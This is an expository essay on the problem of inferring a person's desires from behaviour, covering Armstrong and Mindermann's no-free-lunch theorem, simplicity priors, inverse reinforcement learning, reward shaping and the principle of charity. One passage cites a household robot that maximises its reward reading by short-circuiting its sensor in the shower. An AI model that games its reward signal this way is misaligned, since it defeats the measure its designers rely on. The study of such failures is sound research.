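The indifferent planner is the one from the proof of Theorem 1. On this account the woman wants nothing and just carries out her policy. The greedy planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. To fit it to her behaviour, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she always gets what she wants. On the anti-greedy account she dislikes whatever she does and always picks the worse option.

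On the sensible account, declining the cake is worth 1 to her and eating it is worth 0, but temptation adds 1.5 to the value of eating it at the moment of choice, so she eats it. Nothing similar affects her choice on the way home, and she walks because walking is worth more to her.

For any decomposition, the observer can build a twin that produces the same behaviour. He reverses the sign of every reward and replaces the planner *p* with −*p*, which reverses the signs of the rewards it is given and then does what *p* would do. The two reversals cancel, so −*p*(−R) = *p*(R). In this case, the twin describes a woman who would rather eat the cake and take the bus. She has a general tendency to choose what is worse for her, so she walks. That tendency would also make her decline the cake, but a pull towards cake overcomes it, so she gets what she wanted by accident.

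The last four accounts together cover every possible answer to which of her two choices were mistakes. Someone who wanted to help her would act differently depending on which account he accepted. On the sensible account he would keep cake away from her, and on the twin account he would offer her cake and a bus ticket.

Watching her in more situations only makes the accounts longer. If she takes the stairs instead of the lift, the observer who favours the greedy planner gives the stairs a reward of 1. Watching someone interfere with her choices doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a bakery's manipulative advertising gets her to buy a cake every day. The observer can assume that her desires are unchanged and she acts against them whenever she sees the advertisements, or that she acts rationally throughout and wants to buy cake when she sees them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that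 someone has overridden a person's preferences if he has put her in a situation where she serves them very badly. Whether the bakery has done this depends on the decomposition, so an observer cannot use its interference to decide which decomposition is right.

### How badly a helper can do

To measure what a helper loses by not knowing the woman's reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the difference between the total reward she could have had and the total he achieves for her. They take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that observe their rewards through a faulty channel. One of its examples is a household robot that gets the highest possible reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot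 tell which reading is wrong, the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose that a helper orders for the woman at ten dinners. If she likes cake, each dinner with cake is worth 1 and each dinner without it is worth −1. If she dislikes cake, these values are reversed. When he orders cake *g* times, his regret is 20 − 2*g* if she likes it and 2*g* if she does not. The two regrets add up to 20, the most that any helper could lose, so one of them must be at least 10. He minimises his worst-case regret by ordering cake at five dinners, which makes his regret 10 in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a later theorem of this kind and illustrates it with a machine that can do no better than alternate between two states, losing half of the attainable value.

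The general argument is the same. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy could achieve under R, and *m* the lowest. A helper who achieves a total of G under R achieves −G under −R. His regret is M − G under R and G − *m* under −R. These add up to M − *m*, so the larger is at least half of that. If we choose the R for which M − *m* is greatest, then whatever policy the helper follows, his regret under either R or −R is at least half the maximum possible regret. By Theorem 1, R and −R both fit everything the woman does, so this bound holds even if he knows her policy.

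Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, but the bound guarantees only half of the maximum. The bound also concerns the worst case and gives no probability for it. If a helper thinks the odds are a million to one against a cake-eating woman disliking cake, he can reasonably order it for her, though he needs some basis for those odds. Everitt and colleagues did not find their own result surprising, since allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They took it as a reason to specify what kinds of fault can occur. One of the conference's reviewers told Armstrong and Mindermann that extending the bound to planners had not taken much work, and advised them to emphasise simplicity more.

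### Why simplicity does not pick out her desires

Results like Theorem 1 are called no-free-lunch theorems. They show that an observer who treats every possibility alike can learn nothing. They rarely matter in practice, because people prefer simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect the next number to be 10. The indifferent planner looks like the sort of contrived hypothesis that a preference for simplicity would rule out.

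Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain nearly all of them.

A program that produces any decomposition of the woman's policy, however sensible, needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy itself. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy also needs only a little more code to produce a degenerate decomposition. For the indifferent planner, the extra code sets every reward to 0 and defines a planner that follows the policy whatever the rewards are. For the greedy planner, it gives a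 reward of 1 to whatever action the policy selects and 0 to any other, and defines a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate decompositions are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, so no other decomposition can be much simpler than they are.

How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann identify six basic operations:

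1. Combine a planner with the zero reward function.
2. Combine a reward function with the greedy planner.
3. Apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy.
4. Reverse the signs of both members of a pair.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise.

Applying operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, converts any decomposition into the indifferent one. Applying 3, 6 and 2 converts it into the greedy one, and then applying 4 gives the anti-greedy one. A language is *c*-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor operation 4 on its own, increases the length of the shortest program by more than *c*. It is reasonable without qualification if *c* is a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

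In any *c*-reasonable language, the complexity of each of the three degenerate decompositions is within *c* of that of the simplest decomposition compatible with the policy. If the simplest took 1,000,000 bits and *c* were 200, for example, none of the degenerate ones would take more than 1,000,200. The complexity of any decomposition is also within *c* of that of its sign-reversed version, because operation 4 turns each into the other. In the table, "subtracts 1.5 from eating cake, then takes the lower total" is no more complicated than "adds 1.5 to eating cake, then takes the higher total".

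### Is the sensible account more complex?

The sensible account might still be the simplest of all, since these results do not show that it is more complex than the degenerate ones. Perhaps the shortest way to produce the woman's policy is to write down her love of health and her weakness for cake, then work out what she will do. The shortest program for the indifferent planner would then contain the sensible account, plus a few extra lines to hide it. An observer who always chose the shortest program would choose the sensible account, though the difference in length would be small.

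Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable decomposition of a human policy, meaning one compatible with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They could not prove this without defining "reasonable" exactly, and they point out that anyone who could do that would probably have solved the original problem.

One of their arguments is that human irrationality is very intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full decomposition has to quantify the effect, explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. But the policy must already contain the different prices that people will pay, so it is intricate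 too. The argument shows that the sensible account is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, which is the relevant comparison.

Their better argument is that the sensible account contains information the policy lacks. A person's policy may include paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number and paying more for chocolate that tastes better, but it does not label the first a bias and the second a preference. People do not always agree on such labels. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about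 their own values. If several decompositions are reasonable, a program for one of them has to specify which one, and that takes extra code. This is a good reason to expect any particular reasonable decomposition to be more complex than the policy, but it is less convincing for the simplest reasonable one, which might need very little extra code.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring desires from behaviour. They call this history indicative, "though not a proof". The economists' method of revealed preference comes closest to such a procedure, by assuming that people choose what they prefer. But that assumption can be wrong, because someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal may still have wanted it.

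A reviewer of the draft thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had assumed the complexity of the sensible account without justifying it, but found the explanation in their reply convincing. The reviewer also complained that the constant in their results might be large and asked for an upper limit on it, which the published paper does not give. The size of the constant matters because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A difference of 20 bits is small for a program of a million bits, but it makes the simpler hypothesis about a million times more probable. So two decompositions can have "comparable complexity" in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense and very different probabilities.

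An observer who prefers simple explanations will tend to reject the sensible account if the conjecture is true. If it is false, he may be able to dismiss the degenerate accounts but will still struggle to rule out the twin, because whether it is shorter to maximise rewards or to minimise them depends on the conventions of the programming language. An engineer used to minimising losses would write the twin's version without finding it odd.

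### Choosing a different language or a different measure

A critic could also choose a language that favours the sensible account, so that its program is the single character "0" while every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, and add that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Any two languages agree on the complexity of every object to within a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Their own definition avoids the general problem by requiring only that the six operations have short programs. The language that abbreviates the sensible account to "0" fails this test, because converting "0" into one of the degenerate decompositions would take an enormous amount of code. Its designer would also have needed to know what the woman wants.

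Other critics proposed different measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available action. The indifferent planner is not penalised, because it only has to run the policy. The greedy planner can also avoid the penalty if it can read the program for the reward function, find the policy inside it, and run that policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not exclude the zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone does not exclude the greedy planner. One could also require the two to be about equally complex, but an observer could then use the indifferent planner for the cake and the greedy planner for the journey home. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most suggestions of this last kind were made to avoid the result and had no principled basis.

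A broader objection is that the argument proves too much, since physicists could devise an equally perverse twin for any of their theories, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies by considering a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever favour either theory, but this is harmless because a physicist can use either one for prediction. An observer who only wanted to predict the woman, like Dennett's predictor, would not need to rule out her twin either, but the difference matters to someone who wants to give her what she wants.

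### Restricting the planners

Theorem 1 counts any function from reward functions to policies as a planner, which many people at first find far too generous. When Armstrong gave a talk on the result in July 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that the theorem treats a preference as anything in an agent's head that affects its decisions. In the ordinary sense, someone who prefers one thing to another is more inclined to choose it. The indifferent planner breaks that connection, because the woman would do the same whatever she preferred. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion of preference was needed. He had tried assuming a particular arrangement of knowledge, preferences and actions inside the agent, which excluded a huge number of possibilities but still left far too many.

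*Reward learning summary* contains a proposal for building the connection in. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly selected reward functions, and treats planners with higher scores as more likely. The proposal favours simple reward functions, but a cruder version shows how it works. Suppose that each of the woman's four rewards is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a given situation, a planner that takes the higher reward earns 0.75 on average, one that ignores rewards earns 0.5, and one that takes the lower reward earns 0.25. Averaged over the two situations, the planners in the table score as follows:

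| Planner | Cake | Journey home | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sensible | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign-reversed twin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Anti-greedy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sensible planner earns only 0.5 from the cake because temptation makes the woman eat it whatever the rewards are. The scores correctly rank the indifferent planner, the anti-greedy planner and the twin below the sensible one. But the greedy planner scores highest, and in that account she eats cake because she wants to. An observer who relied on the scores alone would conclude that she has no weakness for cake, or for anything else. To prefer the sensible account, he has to assume that people are fairly rational but prone to certain lapses, including giving in to cake.

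This is true of restrictions on planners generally. The theorem applies only when every planner is allowed, so restricting the planners can avoid its conclusion. But each restriction is an assumption about how people are rational or irrational, and that assumption can't be derived from the woman's policy. The principle of charity would exclude different decompositions depending on how much the principle includes.

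### Assumptions that people share

People often agree when they attribute desires and mistakes to one another. Most people who saw the woman eat the cake and heard her say she regretted it would settle on something like the sensible account. But the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as approximately rational conduct.

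A child could not learn all such assumptions by listening to adults, because some must be in place before the child can use what adults say as evidence. To learn from a remark like "he wanted to catch the ball but he was clumsy", the child must take it as a sincere attempt to say something true, which is already an assumption about what the speaker wants and how well he pursues it. The theorem does not show what these prior assumptions are or how people came by them. People's agreement on them does not show that they are correct, since people could all share the same mistaken assumption.

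In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) went further and wrote that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world". Like Dennett, he regards attributing preferences as a stance that an observer takes for some purpose. The theorem is compatible with this view, but also with there being a fact about the woman's desires that her behaviour does not reveal. His explanation of why the stance seems so natural could be right in either case. He suggests that people instinctively take the same stance towards one another and themselves, so they mistake their attributions of preferences for observations.

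It is an open question how many assumptions a machine would need to share this stance. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) described a hopeful scenario in which programmers label a few examples, for instance that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The machine generalises from these and can then learn the rest from the large psychological literature on biases and preferences. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, he guessed that a few assumptions would probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believed.

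Armstrong's less hopeful scenario is that biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and may resemble one more than it resembles other biases such as hindsight bias. The machine would then make sorting errors as soon as it went beyond its examples, and reading psychology would not correct them. Armstrong points out that a machine could treat the whole literature as behaviour that its authors produced for their own reasons, without taking any of it as true. People do not read it that way because its authors wrote for readers who already shared their assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong.

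## Modellers: assume a decision rule and recover preferences up to a known remainder

Economists and computer scientists routinely estimate people's preferences from their behaviour. They can do this despite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof because they first assume a planner, meaning a rule for how preferences produce choices. They then look for the preferences that best explain the data under that rule. Several sets of preferences may explain the data equally well, but modellers can often prove exactly how those sets differ, as Bolker did for preferences over propositions.

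The practice has a good record. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A similar model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes that its builders had held back for testing. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists had little evidence of what people would do under a lower tax, and could not forecast its effects just by summarising past behaviour. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead used drivers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what they wanted. They calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide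 emissions.

### Revealed preference and noisy choice

The simplest rule is revealed preference, on which the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour in 1938. If a man buys coffee when he could have afforded tea, he reveals that he prefers coffee. An observer can check the rule, because the man should not then buy tea on another day when he could have afforded coffee. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no such reversals, either direct or through a chain of other goods, some utility function ranks every purchase as the best the buyer could afford.

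A consistent record doesn't show that the choices serve the man well. Someone who wishes he could stop smoking but buys cigarettes every morning passes the test. Many people also fail it for trivial reasons, since they walk home on some days and take the bus on others when nothing seems to have changed. Modellers therefore often assume only that people are noisily rational, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. If Q(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the agent, the probability of choosing it is

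P(*a*) = exp(Q(*a*)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(*b*)/σ),

where the sum runs over every available action *b*, and σ is the amount of noise. With σ = 1, the woman who walks home on 73 per cent of days values walking at 1 more than the bus. If she valued it at 2 more, she would walk on 88 per cent. Doubling both the difference and the noise would leave these figures unchanged, so modellers usually set σ to 1 and measure preferences in units of noise.

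Economists usually attribute the noise to things that the woman knows and the observer does not, such as a blister or a heavy bag. She picks the best option every day, but the best option varies. The formula follows exactly if these influences have a Gumbel distribution. Computer scientists often derive the same formula by supposing that the agent values being unpredictable in addition to its other rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of choices, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish them. For a single choice, the formula also fits a woman who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. Her occasional bus ride is then an error, whereas an economist would say that she was right to take the bus when she had a blister.

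### One choir member, two sets of desires

Many choices affect what a person can do later. Economists model these with dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust developed in the 1980s. "Discrete" means the agent picks from a list of actions. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, partly to teach machines tasks, such as scrambling an egg, whose reward function nobody knows how to write down. Both methods give the agent a discount factor β, the weight it puts on a reward one period from now compared with the same reward today. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the state it leads to.

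Suppose a woman can be outside a choir (state A) or in it (state B), and decides each week whether to stay where she is or move. Joining requires an audition, which is worth −2 to her. Each further week in the choir is worth 0.5, and leaving and staying out are each worth 0. If β is 0.9, joining and staying for good is worth −2 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, so joining is better for her than staying out.

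Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to rewrite such rewards without changing what the agent does. Choose any number Φ for each state. Then replace the reward *r* for each move from a state *s* to a state *s*′ with

*r* + βΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Computer scientists call this reward shaping. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, it adds 9 to the reward for joining (0.9 × 10 − 0), −1 to the reward for each further week in the choir (0.9 × 10 − 10), and −10 to the reward for leaving (0.9 × 0 − 10).

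| Move | Original reward | Addition | Rewritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join | −2 | 9 | 7 |
| Stay in | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Leave | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the original rewards, she puts up with an audition because she enjoys singing. Under the rewritten ones, she loves joining, mildly dislikes every rehearsal, and stays only because leaving would be dreadful. But joining and staying for good is still worth 7 − 0.5 × 9 = 2.5, and joining, staying five further weeks and then leaving is worth about −0.16 under either set.

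The additions cancel because each step subtracts what the step before it added. Over any sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, they come to

(βΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + β(βΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = −Φ(*s*₀),

which depends only on where she starts. Shaping therefore raises or lowers the value of all her options in a given state by the same amount. Noisy choices depend only on the differences between options, so they stay the same too.

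### When her circumstances change

An observer who only wants to predict what she will do in the same circumstances can use either set of rewards. But suppose she becomes less patient and β falls to 0.5. All future weeks together now count for as much as one week today. On the original rewards, joining is worth −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so she should stay out. On the rewritten rewards, it is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so an observer who uses them will expect her to join.

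A change in the choir's rules can cause a different kind of error. Suppose every audition used to succeed, but now only one in ten does. With β back at 0.9, being in the choir is worth 5 to her on the original rewards, so an audition is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = −1.55 and she should not audition. The rewritten rewards give the same answer if the observer adds the 9 only when she gets in, as the shaping formula requires. But his data come from years when everyone who auditioned got in, so they fit equally well if he attaches the rewritten reward of 7 to the audition itself. If he does, he will expect her to audition every week until the choir accepts her, then leave immediately so that she can audition again.

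Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard decision rules, an observer cannot guarantee that the inferred rewards will still pick out the right behaviour if the discount factor changes or actions start to have different effects. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely. When they used a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the robot's movements, the robot developed a new crawling gait.

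### Removing the remainder

The choir member's choices leave exactly two numbers open. With σ = 1, the noisy choice formula gives

ln(P(join) / P(stay out)) = Q(join) − Q(stay out),

so an observer who knows how often she joins knows how much better joining is, all things considered. A similar calculation shows how much better it is to stay in than to leave. That makes two facts about four rewards, and the two missing numbers are Φ(A) and Φ(B).

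In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) derived the exact size of this gap for dynamic discrete choice. Modellers usually close it by fixing the reward for one action in every state, which they call the anchor. If they also know the discount factor, the distribution of the noise and the effects of each action, the choices determine all the other rewards. In the choir example, an observer who assumes that staying out and leaving are both worth 0 must accept the original rewards, since the rewritten ones give leaving a reward of −10.

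Some anchors are easy to defend. One study of serial-fiction readers set the reward for giving up a story at 0, since readers who stop get nothing further from it. But a wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly. If the woman dreads leaving, the observer who sets leaving at 0 will conclude that she enjoys singing, and nothing she does in the choir will reveal his mistake. Without any anchor, he can explain any pattern of behaviour by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often she takes it. If she joins in 73 per cent of the weeks when she could, joining gets −0.31 and staying out gets −1.31. This is the noisy counterpart of the greedy planner, and it implies that she wants whatever she tends to do.

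Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a modeller can also recover a reward function up to a constant by observing the behaviour it produces under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. In the choir example, adding 9 to joining, −1 to each week in the choir and −10 to leaving has no effect on behaviour when β is 0.9. When β is 0.5, shaping that adds −1 to each week in the choir must instead add 1 to joining and −2 to leaving. The only change that is undetectable at both discount factors is adding the same number to all four rewards, which is harmless as long as she always has another week ahead of her.

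This method also assumes that the woman's desires stay the same while her patience changes, but she may come to enjoy singing less in the same month that she becomes less patient. A modeller could instead study two people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves results for experts who act in different environments or with different discount factors. But the experts must share a reward function, so the modeller would have to assume that two singers want the same things, which is already a substantial assumption about what each of them wants.

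### Estimating beliefs as well

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In the choir example, the woman would know how likely she is to pass an audition. Without this assumption, her beliefs are also unknown. Even with an anchor in each state, the observer must then work out two rewards, a discount factor and four probabilities (one for each action in each state) from only two choice frequencies.

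*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that modellers can recover beliefs and preferences only by adding restrictions. One is to treat the reward as known and estimate the beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They used a simplified model of the players' beliefs to estimate, from the directions in which players served at each score, how the players thought each direction would affect their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs led the players to serve less well than they could have.

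Tennis suits this method because the rules define winning and professionals have strong reasons to want to win. But suppose a player wins 70 per cent of points when he serves down the middle and 60 per cent when he serves wide, and he keeps serving wide. If he cares only about winning, he must overestimate the wide serve or underestimate the other. If he also enjoys serving wide, and that enjoyment is worth more to him than a tenth of the value of winning a point, his beliefs may be accurate. The estimate of his beliefs depends on ruling out that enjoyment, just as the estimate of the umbrella carrier's belief about rain depended on how much she minded getting wet. It also depends on his acting sensibly on what he believes. According to the survey, there is little work on how to tell whether people choose badly because they cannot work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational.

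### When the decision rule is wrong

No decision rule that modellers use describes people exactly. Most models in inverse reinforcement learning assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that extensive evidence contradicts both assumptions. They doubt that anyone will ever build an error-free model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters how much a wrong rule distorts the inferred preferences.

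How much error the modeller can tolerate depends on the assumed rule. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate asked when the same behaviour would be best under both the inferred reward and the true one. If the modeller wrongly assumes that people always choose optimally, this is never guaranteed, whatever the error. The noisily rational rule identifies the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the formula. But the modeller is guaranteed to rank all possible policies correctly only if the person follows the formula exactly, though the modeller may be wrong about the amount of noise.

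The woman who is tempted by cake fails even the weaker condition, because temptation puts eating ahead of declining by 0.5 at the moment of choice. If her choices are also noisy, with σ = 1, she eats the cake 62 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that she is noisily rational will infer that she prefers eating it by 0.5, although she would be better off by 1 if she declined, and further observation will only make him more confident in this error.

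None of the standard rules can guarantee the right recommendation if the modeller has the wrong discount factor. Suppose the choir member's discount factor is 0.9 but an observer assumes 0.5. If he knows that an audition is worth −2 to her and sees her join for good, he will mistake her patience for enthusiasm and conclude that each week of singing is worth at least 2 to her, four times the true figure. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because modellers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

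These results require the inferred reward to recommend exactly the right behaviour, but slightly wrong preferences would often be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the errors. They concluded that very mild mistakes in the decision rule can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their result concerns what can happen, and experiments are a little more encouraging. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong rules can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the rules become more accurate.

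### Limits on predicting an agent

A modeller can ask what all the sets of attitudes that fit an agent's behaviour have in common, instead of looking for a unique set. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for AI systems, though the mathematics would apply to any agent that meets their assumptions. They assume that the agent has a model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions, and that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The observer can also see the agent's utility, so the only unknown is what the agent believes about unfamiliar conditions.

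In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. The patients can be divided into five equally common kinds, two with good blood pressure and three without. The old treatment cures one of the two kinds with good blood pressure, and the new treatment cures both. Each treatment also cures one of the other three kinds. Overall, the new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one cures 40 per cent.

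Now suppose that every patient takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The system has never seen how the other three kinds of patient respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. It might believe that the new treatment would cure 80 per cent of patients and the old one 20 per cent, or that the new one would cure 40 per cent and the old one 80 per cent. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done. An observer can infer only that the system believes the new treatment's advantage is somewhere between −40 and +80 percentage points, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

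The range narrows if the new condition was already common in the data, and an observer may then be able to rule out some decisions. But if the system knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't let him rule out any. He also can't predict its choices in new conditions if it might be pursuing any goal, rather than the one he can measure. If he can assume that it counts at least 90 per cent of apparently healthy outcomes as good, he can still place the new treatment's advantage between −64 and +82 points. So although Bellot and colleagues already assume that the agent is rational and well informed, they must also assume something about its goal to get informative limits.

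### Does a good enough model make the problem idle?

Modellers can reply that every science relies on assumptions, and that a model needs no philosophical defence if it keeps making correct predictions in new circumstances. For example, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model using only the control group in a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

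Some questions also have the same answer whichever of the remaining reward functions is correct. If the choir introduced a joining fee that lowered the woman's reward by 1, the value of joining would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 under both the original and the rewritten rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports proofs that whole classes of predictions are the same under all the remaining reward functions. Someone who only wants to know how a fee would affect the number of singers doesn't need to know whether they enjoy singing.

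But an accurate prediction supports the decision rule and the preferences only as a pair. Todd and Wolpin's model would have passed the same test with its preferences reversed and a decision rule that made worse actions exponentially more likely. Modellers never consider this version because they assume that better actions are more likely, an assumption they did not learn from any experiment of this kind.

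That rule is a numerical version of the coherence that Davidson's principle of charity requires, and rational expectations is a strong version of its requirement that beliefs be true. Modellers who use an anchor go further and assume in advance how much someone values a particular action. Modellers therefore rely on charity as much as Davidson's interpreter does, but they state their assumptions precisely enough for others to calculate what would follow if one were false.

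Whether that matters depends on what the model is for. Suppose Danish drivers choose cars as Gillingham's model predicts, but partly because they think too little about what they will spend on petrol. The forecast of which cars they would buy under a lower tax could still be correct, but the claim that most of them would be better off might be wrong, because it depends on which of their choices were mistakes.

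## What charity must assume about the content of desires

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even an observer who knows all of a person's behaviour needs assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as nearly rational. The philosophers' principle of charity contains assumptions of both kinds, so it might supply what the observer needs. It easily rules out most of the strange accounts of the woman who eats cake and walks home, but one remains unless charity also limits what a person can sensibly want.

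### Testing each account of the woman

Davidson's requirement of coherence rules out the indifferent planner, because on that account the woman's desires don't explain anything she does. On the accounts given by the anti-greedy planner and the sign-reversed twin, she tends to choose what she wants less, so wanting something counts against doing it. An interpreter who expects desires to be reasons for acting can reject both of these accounts without assuming anything about cake or walking.

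Requiring desires to be coherent does not rule out the greedy account, on which the woman eats cake because she wants to eat cake and walks because she wants to walk. On this account she has a reason for everything she does and always acts on it, so she is more coherent than any real person. Her desires can be coherent even if she takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, because the account can treat tea instead of coffee and tea instead of cocoa as different things to want. An interpreter who objects that nobody sensible cares about that difference is probably right, but is relying on a view about what is worth caring about.

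For two choices, the greedy account is quite believable, since many people like both cake and walking. It becomes absurd when the observer extends it to everything the woman does. On that account, if she locks herself out, adds up a bill wrongly and calls a colleague by the wrong name, she wanted to do each of these things for its own sake. If she says she regrets the cake, she wanted to say so. Logic and decision theory allow such desires, so an interpreter who rejects the account has to presume that people do not have them.

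### Lewis's six constraints

The American philosopher David Lewis made this presumption explicit. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a paper with the same title as Davidson's of the year before, imagined someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and wants to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis was not asking how anyone could find this out in practice. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, and he proposed six constraints that a correct interpretation must satisfy as well as possible:

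- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each thing he does has the highest expected utility of the options open to him.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to have a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants not to say it unless there is a lion, and he believes that the others want the same.
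- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
- Triangle: Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether the interpreter states them in his language or in hers.

Lewis thought there should be a version of the manifestation principle for desires but could not see how to state it. People's assertions are a fairly direct guide to what they believe, but their requests and complaints also depend on manners, tactics and what they think they can get.

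The constraints come from what Lewis called the common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perception and action normally go together. He thought these platitudes also define the words "belief" and "desire", so nothing counts as Karl's system of desires unless it more or less conforms to them. On this view, an interpreter who ascribes to Karl a desire for each of his slips of the tongue both makes an unlikely guess and misapplies the concept of desire.

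Lewis's principle of charity requires Karl and his interpreter to share basic values, meaning things they both want for their own sake, but their other desires may differ. Together with each person's beliefs, these values should yield roughly that person's desires. Suppose that she wants antibiotics for her infected hand and Karl wants a priest to bless his. They can have the same basic values if both want to be well and Karl believes that blessings cure infections. Lewis requires only an approximate match because upbringing also affects the values themselves. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example, and common sense has no exact theory of how people acquire such tastes.

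These constraints count heavily against the greedy account. Shared basic values are unlikely to include locking oneself out. The principle of truthfulness also attributes to the woman a desire not to say she regrets the cake unless she does, so her remark is evidence of real regret. Truthfulness is still an assumption about what she wants, but it covers many of her remarks.

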